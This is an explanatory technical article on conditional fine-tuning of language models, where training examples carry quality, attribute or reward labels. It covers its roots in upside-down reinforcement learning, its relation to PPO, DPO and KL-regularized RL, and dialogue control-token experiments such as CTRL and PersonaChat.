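# Attribute-, reward- and return-conditioned fine-tuning of language models

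## Background: labelling examples and requesting a label

Attribute-, reward- and return-conditioned fine-tuning methods train a language model on text of uneven quality. Each training example is shown to the model with a label that records something about it, such as its source, its toxicity or a grader's score. The model learns what kind of text goes with each label. A user can then write the label they want, and the model produces text like the training examples that had it. Researchers in text generation and reinforcement learning arrived at the idea separately. Since 2022, researchers have also proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chat model to fit people's preferences.

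### What supervised fine-tuning copies

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters until this product is high on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further on instructions and preferences, names Bush, gives the dates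 of his two terms and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of that further training. The developer collects prompts $x$ with responses $y$ and goes on training with the same next-token loss as before. The developer also masks the prompt, so that only the response tokens count and the model does not spend effort on predicting users' questions. For a single example the loss is

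$$L=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. A response token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the sum by making these particular tokens more probable.

Nothing in the formula depends on whether $y$ is any good. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the SFT gradient next to the gradient from reinforcement learning, where the model samples its own response and receives a reward $r$ for it:

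$$\text{SFT: } -\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)\qquad\qquad \text{RL: } \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

The signs differ only because one is a loss to minimize and the other an objective to maximize. The important difference is the factor $r$. In the second expression, a response with zero reward leaves the parameters unchanged, and a negative reward pushes the model away from that response. In the first, rude and excellent answers are both text to imitate, so the model learns to produce each kind about as often as it appears in the data. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), whose *SteerLM* method labels several attributes at once, give this as the reason SFT alone trails RLHF.

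Deleting the bad examples also discards grammar, facts and vocabulary that a model could learn from a mediocre answer. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) labelled 2.8 million sentences from movie reviews for six properties. They then compared one model trained on everything, with the labels in its input, against dedicated models trained only on the sentences that matched a given combination. When few properties were fixed and plenty of sentences matched, the dedicated models sometimes predicted unseen sentences better. As the number of fixed properties grew, the matching data shrank and the labelled model overtook them, because it could share data across labels. These were small recurrent networks, so the crossover point is weak evidence about present models, but the advantage of sharing data is not specific to small recurrent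 networks.

### The recipe

Conditional training, the common core of the methods, keeps all the data and changes the input. It has three steps.

1. Score or tag every example. The label can come from a human rating, a classifier, or metadata such as the website of origin.
2. Train with the label in the input and the loss on the response only. If $c$ is the label, the loss becomes $-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})$, which is the SFT loss with one more thing to the right of the bar.
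3. At inference, write the wanted label into the input and let the model generate.

Suppose a rater has graded four answers to the same question from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). An invented set of training strings might look like this:

```
quality: 4 | Why does ice float? | Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid.
quality: 3 | Why does ice float? | Ice is less dense than water.
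quality: 2 | Why does ice float? | Because it is light.
quality: 1 | Why does ice float? | Because cold things rise.
```

The loss covers only the text after the second bar. At inference the prompt is

```
quality: 4 | Why does ice float? |
```

and the model writes the rest. If these four strings were the whole dataset, the best that a model without labels could do would be to give each answer probability 1/4. Its loss would be $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ per answer, and it would assert that cold things rise in a quarter of its samples. With the labels in view each input has exactly one continuation, the loss can fall to zero, and a request for 4 returns the first answer.

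In real data, most questions occur only once, with one answer and one grade. The model therefore has to learn what answers graded 4 have in common across thousands of questions and apply that to a question for which it has seen no graded answer.

A grader can score a response only once it is complete, but the label comes before the response in the sequence. During training, the responses already exist, so they can be scored and labelled first. At inference, there is no response to score yet, so the label is a request. The requested value is the label in the input, and the achieved value is the score that the finished response receives. The loss does not guarantee that the two agree.

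They can agree only as far as the labels carry information. Ficler and Goldberg tested this by giving their model wrong labels and measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. Perplexity was 24.4 for a model without labels and 23.3 for the labelled model with correct labels. Flipping the label for personal voice raised it to 27.5, while flipping positive to negative sentiment raised it only to 24.3. The difference is probably due largely to how the labels were made. A sentence was labelled personal if it contained "I" or "my", which the model could find in the text. The sentiment label was the score of the entire review, applied to every sentence, including those that expressed little or no sentiment.

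### Two lines of descent

Ficler and Goldberg's work belongs to the first line, conditional text generation. Earlier systems had controlled one property at a time. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, for instance, added a politeness feature to an English–German translation system in 2016. Ficler and Goldberg controlled six properties together, representing each property's value with a small learned vector that entered the network at every step. Later work mostly moved the label into the token sequence. *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (2021) describes the usual form, in which each value, such as "short", becomes a new vocabulary item called a control token, and fine-tuning learns an embedding for it (the vector that represents it in the network). The drawback, as the same paper notes, is that the developer has to fix the set of controls in advance and retrain to add another.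 Keskar, McCann and colleagues had already trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model with control tokens in *CTRL* (2019), taking them from structure that already accompanies raw text.

The second line comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment over many steps and tries to collect reward. The return is the sum of rewards over the remaining steps. Standard algorithms predict returns or search for actions that raise them. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the return an input instead, as part of a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The agent would learn from past experience by treating each stretch of it as a successful response to the command it happened to fulfil. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a small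 environment. From the start, one action earns 2 immediately but leads to a loss of 1 on the next step, and the other earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent takes the first action when asked for a return of 2 in one step or 1 in two steps, and the second when asked for 1 in one step.

Researchers already had reason to doubt that this could work, because supervised learning requires the correct output, whereas a reward only grades the output that was tried. Srivastava and colleagues quote Barto and Dietterich's 2004 judgment that in general one problem cannot be converted into the other. They instead train the agent to follow commands, which they concede does not formally maximize expected return. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) presented nearly the same algorithm at the same time and stated the central observation most clearly, that a trajectory with a low reward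 is still a perfect example of how to earn that reward. Their procedure requests a target value, records what the agent does, relabels each step with the value actually observed, trains on the relabelled data, and then raises the targets. They reported that a significant performance gap to the best reinforcement learning methods remained.

Textbooks have since adopted the approach. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents it in an appendix and advises setting the reward input to its maximum at inference, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches it as "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) brought the two lines of work together in *Quark*. They credit control codes and the Decision Transformer, a 2021 model conditioned on returns, as sources for their use of reward tokens in language models.

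### Kinds of label

A label can be a control token or ordinary text, as in the ice example. With ordinary text, the model starts out with whatever it already associates with a word like "quality". The label can even be feedback in full sentences. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) place a critique of the response between two markers before the instruction. At inference, the user writes the critique they would like the response to receive.

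| Kind of label | What it records | Example | Where it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Where the text came from | `source: encyclopedia` (invented) | Keskar and colleagues |
| Attribute | Rated properties of the response | `toxicity:0,humor:9` | Dong and colleagues |
| Quality | One overall grade | `quality: 4` | The ice example |
| Reward quantile | Rank of the response's reward among all samples | Reward token 5 of 5 | Lu and colleagues |
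| Return | Reward still to be collected, here with a time limit | Return 2, horizon 1 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Verbal feedback | A critique in words | "The generated code is functionally correct, efficient, and compact" | Luo and colleagues |

These kinds of label overlap (the SteerLM string includes a quality score among its attributes), and they differ mainly in how much information they discard. Luo and colleagues point out that a redundant but correct response and a compact one full of typos might both receive a reward of 0.8. A written critique distinguishes the two. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places training methods on a scale of compression, with training on whole critiques at one end and single-number preferences at the other. It also warns that a model trained to follow critiques may follow wrong ones.

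Some current models have a control that looks much like a label. Lambert mentions OpenAI's gpt-oss, where the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) sets reasoning effort to low, medium or high. He adds that the training behind such settings is poorly documented, so it is unclear how much of it is conditional training in the sense used here.

### Reward models, PPO and DPO

Several of these labels require a reward model, which is a model that scores responses. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number, then training it on pairs of responses that people have compared. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being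 preferred. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a raw score such as 2.3 can only be interpreted by comparison with other scores from the same model. This makes the raw score awkward as a label, and using its rank among those scores avoids the problem.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind much of early RLHF. The model samples responses, the reward model scores them, and a penalty is subtracted for drifting from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The penalty estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A further network, the value function, predicts the score to be expected at each token, and the advantage $A$ is the amount by which the outcome beat that prediction. PPO then maximizes

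$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $a$ is the token, $s$ the text before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the model that produced the sample. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with positive advantage gains probability until it is 20% more likely than when the model sampled it, and then its gradient is zero until the next round of sampling.

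Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither the sampling nor a separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_c)-d(y_r)]\big),\qquad d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $d(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response above its value under the fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the loss falls as $d$ rises for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lambert describes DPO as much simpler to implement than PPO and less compute-intensive, and the usual argument for conditional training is the same. But the gradients of PPO and DPO lower the probability of bad responses, whereas conditional training also trains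 the model to write them, by raising their probability under the low label.

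## What conditioning on a label does to the output distribution

With unlimited data and a large enough network, the model that minimizes the conditional training loss gives each response $y$ the probability $p(y\mid x,c)$ that it has among training examples with the same prompt $x$ and label $c$. Real models only approximate this distribution, but it is simple enough to work out exactly, and it determines much of what the method can do.

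### A reweighting of the base distribution

A labelled example comes about in two steps. A person or a model writes a response $y$ to the prompt, with probability $p(y\mid x)$, and then a grader gives it the label $c$, with probability $p(c\mid x,y)$. The product is the probability of the pair. The same pair also has probability $p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$, and setting the two equal gives Bayes' rule:

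$$p(y\mid x,c)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)}{p(c\mid x)}\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)$$

The factor $p(y\mid x)$ is the base distribution, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ regardless of label. The factor $p(c\mid x,y)$ is the probability that this response receives label $c$. The denominator, $p(c\mid x)$, is the share of all responses to $x$ that receive the label. It is the same for every $y$ and makes the probabilities sum to one. Conditioning therefore raises the probability of responses that are more likely than average to receive the requested label, and lowers the probability of those that are less likely.

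Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, derive the same identity for several attributes jointly and build a revised SteerLM on it. Their setup also shows that the base distribution can differ from what the model would have written before fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 70B on 100,000 labelled conversations, about 93% of which other models had generated. Conditioning the resulting model on a label therefore selects mostly among the other models' responses rather than Llama's own.

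A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to apply the reweighting before the response exists. Bayes' rule also holds for each token:

$$p(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})=p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{p(c\mid x,y_{\le t})}{p(c\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The fraction is the factor by which token $y_t$ changes the chance of earning the label. In the ice example, the two answers that begin with "Because" have grades 1 and 2. A grade of 4 is impossible after that word, so the word has probability zero when the requested grade is 4. Multiplying the fractions over all tokens cancels everything except $p(c\mid x,y)/p(c\mid x)$, which is the factor for the whole response. Training on labelled text fits the product directly, and the model never computes these chances separately.

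### Noisy labels

Suppose that 80% of the responses to a prompt are good, and that a classifier labels good and bad responses correctly 90% of the time. Good responses labeled "good" make up $0.8\times0.9=0.72$ of the data, and bad responses labeled "good" make up $0.2\times0.1=0.02$. A perfectly trained model asked for "good" would therefore write a good response with probability $0.72/0.74$, or about 97%. It would still write a bad response about once in 37 attempts, because one in 37 of the training responses labeled "good" is bad.

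The same classifier does much worse when good responses are rare. If only 20% of the base responses are good, good responses labelled "good" make up 18% of the data and bad responses labelled "good" make up 8%, so a model asked for a good response gives one 69% of the time.

One possible remedy is to give the label more weight. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, run one network with and without the label and multiply the difference between the two outputs by a factor $w$. In the notation used here, they sample from $p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)^w$. They worked on control tasks, with networks that generate an action by gradually removing noise, and not on language models. With $w=2$ the first example improves from 97% to 99.7%, but only if the errors are random, so that any bad response has a 10% chance of passing. If the classifier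 always passes the same bad responses, then $p(c\mid x,y)$ is 1 for them, and raising it to a power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues note that $w$ should make no difference for a hard 0/1 label like the one they used. In their experiments it helped anyway, probably because the trained network had learned only a smoothed version of the label.

### Requesting the top fifth

Suppose the developer samples many responses to one prompt, ranks them by reward, divides the ranking into $K$ equal groups, and labels each response with its group, or reward quantile. A response's reward determines its group, so $p(c\mid x,y)$ is 1 inside the requested group and 0 outside it, and $p(c\mid x)=1/K$. Requesting the top group therefore multiplies the probability of every response in it by $K$ and reduces the probability of all other responses to 0.

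The KL divergence of the new distribution $q$ from the base distribution $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Here the ratio is $K$ for every response that remains, so the divergence is $\log K$. For $K=5$ it is 1.61 nats. A request for the bottom fifth, or the middle one, also moves the model 1.61 nats, since the distance depends on how rare the label is and not on whether it is a good one. A label that most responses earn moves the model very little. If 1% of responses contain a curse, requesting a response without one costs $\log(1/0.99)$, or 0.01 nats.

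We can calculate the increase in average reward that corresponds to the 1.61 nats if we assume that the rewards of the base responses are normally distributed. The top fifth then begins 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, where the standard normal density is 0.280. Dividing this density by 0.2 puts the average reward in the top fifth at 1.40 standard deviations above the base mean.

The natural comparison is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest reward. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) places it in the same family as most alignment methods, which multiply the base distribution by a non-decreasing function of the reward. That function is a step for a top-quantile label and $nQ^{n-1}$ for best-of-$n$, where $Q$ is the fraction of base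 responses with a lower reward. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the base distribution is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 0.81 nats for $n=5$. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of five responses is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-5 therefore has half the KL divergence of the top-fifth label and more than four fifths of its gain in reward, but it requires five samples per response instead of one.

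Earlier papers often stated the formula for best-of-$n$ without an important condition. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, and that it is close when each single response is improbable. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. No value of $n$ can move that model by more than $\log 2=0.69$ nats, and best-of-5 moves it by 0.55 nats instead of the 0.81 that the formula gives. Ties also cause a problem for quantile labels, because no distinct top fifth exists if half of the responses share the highest reward.

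### What KL-regularized reinforcement learning selects

Written for whole responses, with the base distribution as the reference model, PPO's penalized objective for a model $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimum is itself a reweighting of the base distribution, the exponential tilt:

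$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one substitution. Solving this equation for $p$ and putting the result into the KL term cancels the rewards and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. Korbak proves the result this way in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

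Korbak and colleagues also express the tilt as conditioning on a label. They use a reward $r$ that is never positive and a yes/no label that is "yes" with probability $e^{r}$. If $r$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then $e^r$ is the probability that it is inoffensive, and conditioning on "yes" gives the tilt with $\beta=1$. For other values of $\beta$, one can imagine a grader who accepts each response at random, with a probability that falls by the same factor for every point of reward lost. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the log-likelihood, so a strong KL penalty corresponds to a modest update.

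For a normal reward with standard deviation 1, the tilt raises the mean by $1/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is $1/(2\beta^2)$, so the increase equals $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At a KL divergence of 1.61 nats, the same as for the top-fifth label, $\beta$ is 0.56 and the mean rises by 1.79 standard deviations. The table also gives the win rate, the chance that a response beats a random one from the base distribution.

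| Selection | KL (nats) | Mean gain (standard deviations) | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-5 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 83% |
| Exponential tilt | 0.81 | 1.27 | 82% |
| Best-of-12 | 1.57 | 1.63 | 92% |
| Top-fifth label | 1.61 | 1.40 | 90% |
| Exponential tilt | 1.61 | 1.79 | 90% |

Conditioning on the label raises the mean reward less than the tilt does because the hard cut ignores how far a response is above or below the threshold. It removes a response 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and makes responses at 0.9 and 3 both five times as likely. The tilt with the same KL divergence keeps a response at 0.5 with about half its old probability and makes one at 3 more than 40 times as likely. These rare, very good responses raise the mean a great deal but hardly affect the win rate, which is about the same for the label and the tilt. Gui and colleagues' formula gives 93% as the highest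 possible win rate at 1.61 nats. The hard cut therefore loses a significant amount of average reward but only a little of the achievable win rate against the base model.

The figure of 1.79 is specific to the normal distribution. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved that if extreme rewards are at least about as rare as under a normal distribution, the gain has an upper bound that grows with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) showed that for any reward distribution, the gain of the tilt is exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the normal case both divergences are 1.61, so the gain is $0.557\times3.22=1.79$.

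It is also an upper limit that actual training may not reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated this limit for a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-$n$ came close to it, while PPO and GRPO (a PPO variant that scores each sample relative to others for the same prompt) stayed well below. The tilt's advantage over the top-fifth label is therefore not evidence that PPO beats conditional training in practice.

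Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, since either can go wrong on its own. Conditional training and KL-regularized reinforcement learning differ in both. Conditioning on a quantile label reweights the original model's distribution by a step function of reward, while KL-regularized reinforcement learning reweights it by an exponential. Reinforcement learning then minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is large when the model generates text that has almost no probability under the target. Supervised training minimizes the divergence in the other direction, which is large when the model gives too little probability to text that is likely under the target. If the network cannot match its target exactly, reinforcement learning tends to miss some good responses, while supervised training tends to produce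 some bad ones.

### Quantiles pooled over prompts

The discussion so far assumes that the developer ranks responses to the same prompt against each other. That requires many graded responses per prompt, but most datasets have only one. The usual alternative is to rank all responses to all prompts together, as Lu and colleagues do for the reward tokens in Quark.

With pooled quantiles, the top group still contains one fifth of the data, but its share of the responses to a particular prompt, $P(\text{top}\mid x)$, can be anything from 0 to 1. The identity then gives a shift of $\log 1/P(\text{top}\mid x)$ for that prompt. Suppose that half of the prompts are easy, with 38% of their responses in the pooled top fifth, and half are hard, with 2%, so that the average is 20%. The same label then shifts the model by 0.97 nats on an easy prompt and 3.91 nats on a hard one. If rewards are normal within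 each prompt, with a standard deviation of 1, mean reward rises by 1.00 and 2.42 respectively. The average shift is 2.44 nats, which is larger than $\log 5$. The average exceeds $\log 5$ whenever the shares differ between prompts, because $\log 1/p$ is convex in $p$.

The selection is most severe on hard prompts, which also have the least data behind it. In this example, the 10,000 training examples include 1,900 top responses to easy prompts and 100 to hard ones, so 95% of the responses with the top label answer easy prompts. The label partly reflects how easy the prompt was, and the prompt is already part of the model's input. If the reward depends on the prompt alone, $p(c\mid x,y)$ equals $p(c\mid x)$, the two cancel, and the label has no effect on the response.

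Pooling scores across prompts also means that the arbitrary constant in the scores of reward models trained on comparisons matters again. Wang and colleagues point out that this constant can differ between prompts, so a score of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a score of 2 on another. These differences affect the labels in a pooled ranking, but not when responses are ranked within each prompt. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by instead training their reward model to predict ratings on a fixed scale.

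### The limit of one round

The mean gain from requesting a label has a simple general form. Monteiro Paes and colleagues express the gain of the tilt as a covariance under the base distribution, and the same algebra works for any label:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,c]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(x,y),\,p(c\mid x,y)\big)}{p(c\mid x)}$$

Conditioning on a label raises the expected reward only to the extent that the label and the reward vary together among responses the base distribution already contains. If every response to a prompt is equally bad, the covariance is zero and even the best label changes nothing. The formula also applies when the reward model is flawed. If its scores correlate at 0.7 with what people want, and both are normally distributed, the top-fifth label raises true quality by 0.98 standard deviations instead of 1.40, while the KL divergence from the base distribution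 is still 1.61 nats. In tasks where chance decides part of the outcome, a high label partly reflects luck, so conditioning on it can favor poor actions.

Bayes' rule also limits how much conditioning can raise the probability of any single response. Since $p(c\mid x,y)$ cannot exceed 1, no response becomes more than $1/p(c\mid x)$ times as likely as before, and a response with probability zero stays at zero. If the base distribution produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, conditioning on the top fifth of responses raises that to at most once in 200.

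The developer can get past the factor-of-five cap by drawing new responses under the top label, ranking them afresh and training again. If both rounds work perfectly, the new top fifth is the top 4% of the original distribution, 3.22 nats from the original and 2.15 standard deviations above its mean. In theory, a single round with 25 quantiles would do the same. But 100 original responses to a prompt include only about four from the top 4%, whereas 100 new ones drawn after a perfect first round include about 20, which gives the model many more examples to learn from. New samples can also include good responses that were too rare to appear in the first dataset.

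The other way to exceed the limit is to generalize across prompts and labels. The identity doesn't cover this because it applies to each prompt separately and assumes a perfect fit. A network shares its parameters between prompts, so it may learn from thousands of easy questions that top answers include arithmetic checks, and then include such checks when asked for a top answer to a hard question for which the data contain none. For such a question $p(c\mid x)$ is zero and Bayes' rule gives no prediction, so experiments are needed to find out whether the request produces a better answer or only one that looks like a top answer.

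## Control tokens for style, specificity and safety in dialogue

Researchers tested conditional training on stories, reviews and chat several years before proposing it as a substitute for RLHF. Many of the properties they tried to control are easy to measure, such as whether a reply contains a question, so these experiments give some of the clearest early evidence on whether a model's output matches the label it is given.

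### Source codes in CTRL

A text's source is the easiest label to obtain, because nobody has to grade anything. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL from scratch on 140 GB of text from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news sites, 45 Reddit forums and several other collections. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and started each one with a control token for its collection, so even a passage from the middle of a novel had a label. Other labels, such as a review's star rating or an article's web address, stayed where they occurred in the text, often at the start of a document.

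These labels changed topic and style together. Given the prompt "A knife", CTRL writes a horror scene under the Horror token and a satisfied customer's account under the Reviews token. Adding a rating of 5.0 or 1.0 after the Reviews token produces praise or complaint. Given an invented CNN URL about a US president meeting a British prime minister, CTRL writes about Bush and Blair if the URL is dated September 2007, Obama and Cameron if it is dated 2014, and Trump and May if it is dated 2018. The model had learned roughly who held office when, though Gordon Brown had replaced Blair in June 2007. These samples were selected, so they don't show how often the labels work.

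The labels also make it possible to ask which part of the training data a given text most resembles. This uses Bayes' rule in the other direction:

$$p(c\mid y)\;\propto\;p(y\mid c)\,p(c)$$

To rank the likely sources of a text $y$, the user multiplies the probability of $y$ under each source label $c$ by the prior probability of that source. Keskar and colleagues gave all sources the same prior, because the largest collections dominated the ranking when priors matched each source's share of the training data. For "Global warming is a lie." the top source is a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions, followed by one for conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the top source is a forum for simple explanations. Keskar and colleagues warn that the ranking describes correlations in the training data and does not measure whether a statement is true.

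### Conditional training against weighted decoding

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, measured control much more carefully. They used PersonaChat, a task in which two strangers with short assigned biographies get to know each other, and a small recurrent network that they had pretrained on Twitter exchanges. They compared conditional training with weighted decoding, which leaves the model as it is and changes the score of each candidate word $w$ during generation:

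$$\log P(w\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w)$$

Each $f_i$ is a feature of the word, such as its rarity, and the developer chooses the weight $\lambda_i$. Exact conditioning on a label has the same form, but the correction is the log of the per-token factor from Bayes' rule. Weighted decoding replaces this factor with a hand-written rule, so it needs no labelled examples, but it can only control attributes that a rule about single words can express.

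For conditional training, See and colleagues automatically labeled each response, represented each label as a learned vector of ten numbers, and fed this vector to the network at every step of the response.

See and colleagues defined specificity by how rare the words in a response are. If $R$ is the number of responses in the dataset and $c_w$ is the number that contain word $w$, the word's rarity is $\log(R/c_w)$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A response's specificity is the average rarity of its words. They sorted the responses by specificity into ten equal-sized buckets.

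They treated questions differently, because a good conversation partner asks questions on some turns and not on others. Their label has eleven settings, from 0 to 10, and they assigned training examples to the settings at random so that a fraction $i/10$ of the responses under setting $i$ contained a question mark. The user chooses one setting for the whole conversation, and the model determines which turns include a question.

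| Attribute | Label in conditional training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question-asking | Target share of responses with a question mark | Achieved shares from 1.4% to 97.7% |
| Specificity | Ten buckets of average word rarity | Achieved averages from 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Relatedness to the partner's last message | Buckets of similarity between sentence embeddings | Very weak effect |
| Repetition of the model's earlier messages | Buckets of word overlap | No useful control |

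The repetition label failed because people seldom repeat themselves, so the training data contained too few repetitive examples for the model to learn what the label meant. According to See and colleagues, the relatedness label failed because the model could learn simple properties of the response but not its relationship to the input.

Weighted decoding produced a wider range of specificity than conditional training, from 0.11 to 0.40, but its replies stopped making sense at the extremes. In reply to someone studying law, the most generic setting gave "Oh" and the most specific gave a string of rare words in several languages. Conditional training's replies ranged only from "Sounds like you are a great person!" to "That sounds like a rewarding career!", but they all made sense.

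Raising the requested specificity bucket from 0 to 9 also reduced the share of responses containing a question from 49% to 8.5%. This is an example of entanglement, where requesting one attribute changes another because the two were correlated in the training data. Questions such as "What do you do?" consist of very common words, so the specific buckets probably contained few of them. With weighted decoding, 46% of responses at about the specificity of bucket 7 contained a question, compared with 17% for the conditional model.

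Controls can also interfere with each other. See and colleagues used weighted decoding to discourage the model from repeating word pairs from its earlier messages. This blocked pairs such as "do you", so the highest question setting produced a question in only 80% of messages. The rate rose to 99.5% when they applied the repetition penalty only to complete candidates after the search.

More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 versions of the model and rated the conversations. The best question setting was 7, at which 66% of responses contained a question, compared with 29% of messages from human players in the dataset. Setting 4 received the highest rating for listening. The maximum setting scored lower on engagingness than setting 7, although only 12% of crowdworkers said that it asked too many questions. The developer therefore has to find the right setting by experiment, and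 it depends on which quality matters most.

The gains from conditional training itself were modest. On a four-point scale, average engagingness was 2.35 for the original model, 2.89 after weighted decoding removed most of the repetition, and 3.07 with question setting 7 added. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9, and each version received more than 100 ratings, so each average has a standard error of about 0.09. The gain from reducing repetition is much larger than chance would explain, but the further 0.18 from the question label could be due to chance.

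Weighted decoding for specificity also did better in direct comparisons. Crowdworkers found the moderately specific weighted-decoding model more interesting than the repetition-controlled model in 75.5% of comparisons, compared with 56.2% for the conditional model with similar word rarity. The missing questions may explain part of this difference.

### Style, gender and faithfulness labels

Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, used a much larger set of labels and a much larger model (2.7 billion parameters). The labels were 217 styles, such as "curious", "scholarly" and "cruel", from a dataset in which people had discussed images in an assigned style. Models trained directly on that dataset referred to images that were not there, so Smith and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the dataset, used it to label ordinary conversations,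 and fine-tuned the chat model on those.

The classifier identified the assigned style only 13% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing, but its labels were still useful. When people chatted with the model and guessed its style from five options, they were right 41% of the time if every training example had a label and 35% if a quarter of the examples had none. When the model was given no label at inference, they were right 14–18% of the time, about the same as guessing. People rated the styled replies as slightly less human, at 3.8 to 3.9 on a five-point scale instead of 4.1, but not significantly more or less engaging.

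On conversations about images, with all styles requested equally often, the classifier recognized the requested style in 17–18% of the model's replies, compared with 13% of replies by people deliberately writing in that style. The model had evidently learned the classifier's version of each style, which was narrower than the human one.

Smith and colleagues also tested a method that leaves the chat model's weights unchanged and uses gradients from a style classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation. It matched the requested style in 1.7% of replies and took 46 seconds per reply. Under the same conditions, the model trained on labels matched the style in 7.1% of replies and took 1.7 seconds per reply. With only two classes, positive and negative, the accuracies were much closer in relative terms, at 77% for the gradient method and 82% for the model trained on labels. Conditional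 training requires more computation before deployment, but afterwards it adds only one token to each request.

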